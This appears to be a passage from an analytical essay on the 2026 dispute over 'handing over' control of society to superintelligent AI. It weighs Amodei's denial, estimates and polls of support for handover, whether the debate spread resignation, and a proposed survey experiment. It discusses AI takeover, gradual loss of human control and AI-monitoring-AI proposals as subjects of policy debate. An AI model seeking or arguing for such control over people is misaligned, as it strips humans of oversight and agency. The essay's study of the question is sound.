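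Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes several versions of handover in the essay "Against Against Handover". Teslo thinks Alexander favors the fifth, titled "God". If we built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that we could ever establish that an AI was so benevolent, and asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

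The resigned AI developer in Teslo's essay is much less enthusiastic. He said rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other future for humanity after superintelligence, which he thought nobody could now stop. He was most afraid that everyone might die. Alexander would hand over control only to an AI that had earned our trust, while the developer merely hopes the AI will be kind. He expects something closer to a takeover than a handover, because humanity would have no real choice.

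Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, starts from nearly the same premises and reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks every other plan he knows of for a world with superintelligence is either worse than handover or too unstable to last. Since he also opposes handover, his remaining option is not to build superintelligence. This is an argument by elimination, so a good plan that nobody has thought of yet would defeat it, and Mowshowitz says he would love to see one.

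He and the developer agree that superintelligence probably leads to rule by AI or something worse, but they disagree about whether anyone can stop it from being built. Neither seems to have been moved much by descriptions of how well an AI might govern. If they are typical, believing that a halt is impossible leads to resignation more than hoping for a good ruler does.

### Whether Anthropic's chief executive supports handover

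The dispute reached a wider audience on November 25, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions who described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills connected this view to Dario Amodei, who said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. An old company slide, made public through a lawsuit, described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

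Amodei replied in a post the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him insisting that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes". The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026) gives more of the post. Amodei wrote that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished handing over all control from letting AIs do particular jobs, such as driving, designing cancer drugs or writing software. He thought society might need to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs without human involvement.

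Williams doesn't believe the denial, arguing that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. But Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said publicly. The closest he found to a counterexample was the slide, which he dates to 2023 and doubts had full corporate approval.

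I think Amodei has the stronger argument about the quotations Mills collected. Most are about delegating particular kinds of decisions, and in the same period Amodei said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if humans decided worse. His remark about AIs distributing resources is closer to describing government by AI, but he offered it as one possibility and added that human values might guide the distribution. We can't infer his employees' beliefs from any of this, so Williams could be right about them even if wrong about Amodei.

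Amodei's distinction may also be hard to maintain in practice. A society that lets AIs drive its cars and design its drugs hasn't given up control, but one that also lets them run its research, its defenses and its economy may have little control left. According to The Straits Times, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was already writing more than 90 percent of the company's code in September. Engineers let it do so because it is fast and useful, and they didn't need to be persuaded by arguments for benevolent AI rulers. People could gradually hand over control this way without ever approving of it.

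### How many people support it

The most commonly cited estimate in the dispute is that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. Williams attributes it to Teslo and adds that the view is even more common inside AI companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the essay, which draws on conversations there and overheard remarks. Such evidence can show that some people hold the view, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many do.

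Even a random sample of that size would be imprecise. If Teslo had questioned 40 randomly chosen people and 14 had supported handover, the result would be 35 percent, with a margin of error from about 20 to 50 percent. Conversations aren't random samples, either. If only 20 percent of the community supports handover, but supporters are twice as likely as other people to bring it up, one-third of the people a newcomer hears from will be supporters. The share will also be one-third if true support is 50 percent but supporters are embarrassed and only half as likely as others to speak. An impression of 30 to 40 percent therefore fits a wide range of true figures.

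The second possibility is plausible. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of handover a "silent consensus". He told Mills that it was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though people don't always think handover is good. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that Ball himself opposes it.

Ball's qualification points to a deeper problem with the estimate, because "supports handover" can mean several things. A person might want an AI to govern, expect it to happen, or prefer it only to the other possible results of building superintelligence. Teslo's developer expects it and prefers it to extinction, but says he doesn't want it, so whether he belongs in the 30 to 40 percent depends on which meaning is used. This matters for the defeatism objection because someone who considers handover the least bad result of building superintelligence may still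 want a halt.

The evidence about the public is better. In *Rule by AI*, a written interview with Claude, Koenfucius (2026) mentions a Blue Rose Research poll in which two-thirds of respondents rejected living like well-cared-for "pet dogs", in comfort but with little role or control. Claude adds that six in ten rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm, but that figure is worth checking against the poll because it comes from the chatbot.

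The comparison with pets was bound to put people off, but most seem to have rejected the more flattering description too. Up to four in ten still accepted the benevolent superintelligence or weren't sure. If most of them accepted it, the public would be about as favorable as Teslo estimates the AI safety community to be. Williams may well be right that handover is extremely unpopular with the public and mainstream in effective altruism, but these two numbers can't establish the contrast. That would require asking both groups the same question.

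Many Americans wanted to slow AI down long before the dispute over handing control to it, so the dispute was not what first made them wary. In April 2023, 69 percent of American adults told the polling firm YouGov that they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 percent wanted superhuman AI developed only once it was provably safe and controllable, or never. Neither poll asked about an enforced international halt, and their questions differ too much to show a trend.

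### Whether the talk spread resignation

On one reading of the dispute, years of discussion about good AI rulers made the people building AI comfortable with the end of human control. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regard yielding to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Some responses to Bentham's Bulldog in Forethought's newsletter also fit this reading. One reader thought that human disempowerment of some kind was "all but inevitable" in the long term and that the important question was how it happened. Another said the proposal was plausibly better than what they expected otherwise.

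These people may have been resigned before they took an interest in good AI rulers. Someone who has decided that AI will end up in charge naturally wonders what sort of AI it will be, and takes comfort in the thought of a kind one. The developer explained his view in this order. He first described the technology as unstoppable, then turned to the AI ruler. One of the newsletter's warmest commenters had written a thesis on superintelligence as philosopher kings in 2024, so the 2026 essay can't have converted that reader. Other readers were unmoved, including one who wrote only "Oh hell no".

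Competition could also have made AI companies resigned to handing over control, even if nobody had ever written about benevolent AI. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but that organizations end up bringing it about faster whatever their original goal. In roon's view, betting on machines has been the best predictor of success for decades.

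Resignation doesn't always weaken support for a halt, either. Teslo told *The New York Times* that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. These people have lost faith in their own companies' restraint, but they might welcome a law that restrained everyone. The self-fulfilling mechanism behind the defeatism objection requires a loss of confidence that governments can act together. The developer seems to have lost that confidence, but it is unknown how many of his colleagues have.

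### Whether exposure strengthened the case for stopping

The other reading is that discussing the idea openly turned people against it. Several prominent people did reject handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. The researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak also opposed it, as did Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, who told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humans, "not to robots, not to agents".

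The speakers gave up nothing by saying much of this. Some AI leaders privately complained to Mills that talk of giving AIs decision-making power was feeding a public backlash, so they had a commercial reason to denounce it whatever they thought. Altman and Wang also compete with Anthropic. According to 凤凰网, Amodei accused his rivals of taking positions for effect while selling products that automate tasks just as his do. His own denial was equally convenient, since it came six days after the date set for Anthropic's stock market debut.

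People can also oppose handover without supporting a halt. Altman and Wang are still trying to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz welcomed the many statements against handover but complained that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." Amodei's suggestion about limiting recursive self-improvement comes closer to restraint, but the dispute probably didn't prompt it. Anthropic had already said in early November, weeks before Mills's article, that it wasn't safe to let Claude build the next frontier model without meaningful human oversight.

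Barak better illustrates how rejecting handover can lead toward restraint. As Mowshowitz describes Barak's proposal, humans would stay in charge by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak thinks that on the current path we will fail at this and quickly lose control. Success would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Anyone who takes human control seriously may reach the same conclusion. Apollo Research makes the more modest request that companies report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated, which would at least help officials notice a handover in progress.

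Most of the people who drew the strongest conclusions from the dispute already opposed the AI industry. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) used Amodei's denial to argue that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with racing to build machines that replace people, since "no one voted for this". Lovely already called that race the "Obsoleting Project". The growing backlash against AI could also be a cause of the attention to stories like Mills's, rather than a result of it, because it makes journalists more likely to look for such stories and critics more likely to pass them on.

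Exposure could even hurt the campaign for a halt by dividing it. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruism is entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI decide the future, and that humanists should lead the opposition instead. But many of the researchers a government would need to design and monitor a halt are effective altruists. If campaigners stop trusting them, opposition to AI may become more popular but less competent. Successor planners would be easy to mistake for supporters of handover, so they risk losing campaigners' trust too.

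The dispute provides fair evidence that public figures find handover embarrassing to defend, but very little evidence that discussing it led anyone to accept it or to support a halt. Discussion could have either effect, depending on the person. An engineer who already expects to lose control might find the thought of a good AI comforting, while a voter hearing about the idea for the first time might be appalled.

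### An experiment that could tell them apart

A survey experiment could settle much of this by deciding at random who reads what. Researchers would recruit one sample from the general public and another from AI companies and safety organizations, extending the test of engineers suggested in connection with the climate experiments. Each participant would read one of five texts of similar length:

- an article about how factories make computer chips, for comparison
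- an argument that a well-tested AI could govern better than people
- a news report that many AI developers favor handing control to such an AI
- an argument that nobody can stop the development of superintelligence
- a short successor-planning proposal whose author openly prefers a halt

If talk of good AI rule spreads resignation, people who read the second text should support a halt less than those who read about chips. If exposure provokes opposition, the news report should increase support for a halt. The fourth text tests whether resignation instead leads to interest in good AI rulers. Resignation does so if the fourth text makes readers warmer toward a benevolent AI ruler and the second text doesn't make readers more pessimistic about a halt. The last text tests successor planning directly, so researchers don't have to infer its effects from a dispute about handover.

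The questions afterward should separate attitudes that the 30 to 40 percent estimate may combine. Participants would say whether they want an AI to govern, whether they expect one to, whether they think a halt is possible, whether they would support a halt, and how many other people they think would support it. The last question matters because a halt can fail if people misjudge how much others support it. The researchers could also pay everyone $10 and let them give some of it to a campaign for a halt, then ask the same questions a month later to see whether any change lasted.

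The public sample would need to be large enough to detect a fall of about a tenth in support for a halt, roughly the break-even limit in the main moral hazard example. If half of the public supports a halt to begin with, that is a fall of five percentage points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in all. With 150 insiders in each group, they could reliably detect only a change of about 16 points or more. Asking the main question both before and after the reading would help. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.8, the researchers could detect a change of about ten points among insiders, though people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it.

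Insiders may also be unwilling to admit that they favor handover, now that the heads of their companies have denounced it. A list experiment can estimate their support without asking any of them to admit it. Half of the participants see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "humanity should eventually let AI decide its future". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion about any one of them. If the average is 2.0 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, about 30 percent agree with the extra statement. This method needs many more participants than a direct question, and several hundred insiders would give only a rough estimate. The researchers should run it before showing anyone the five texts, so that reading them can't affect the result.
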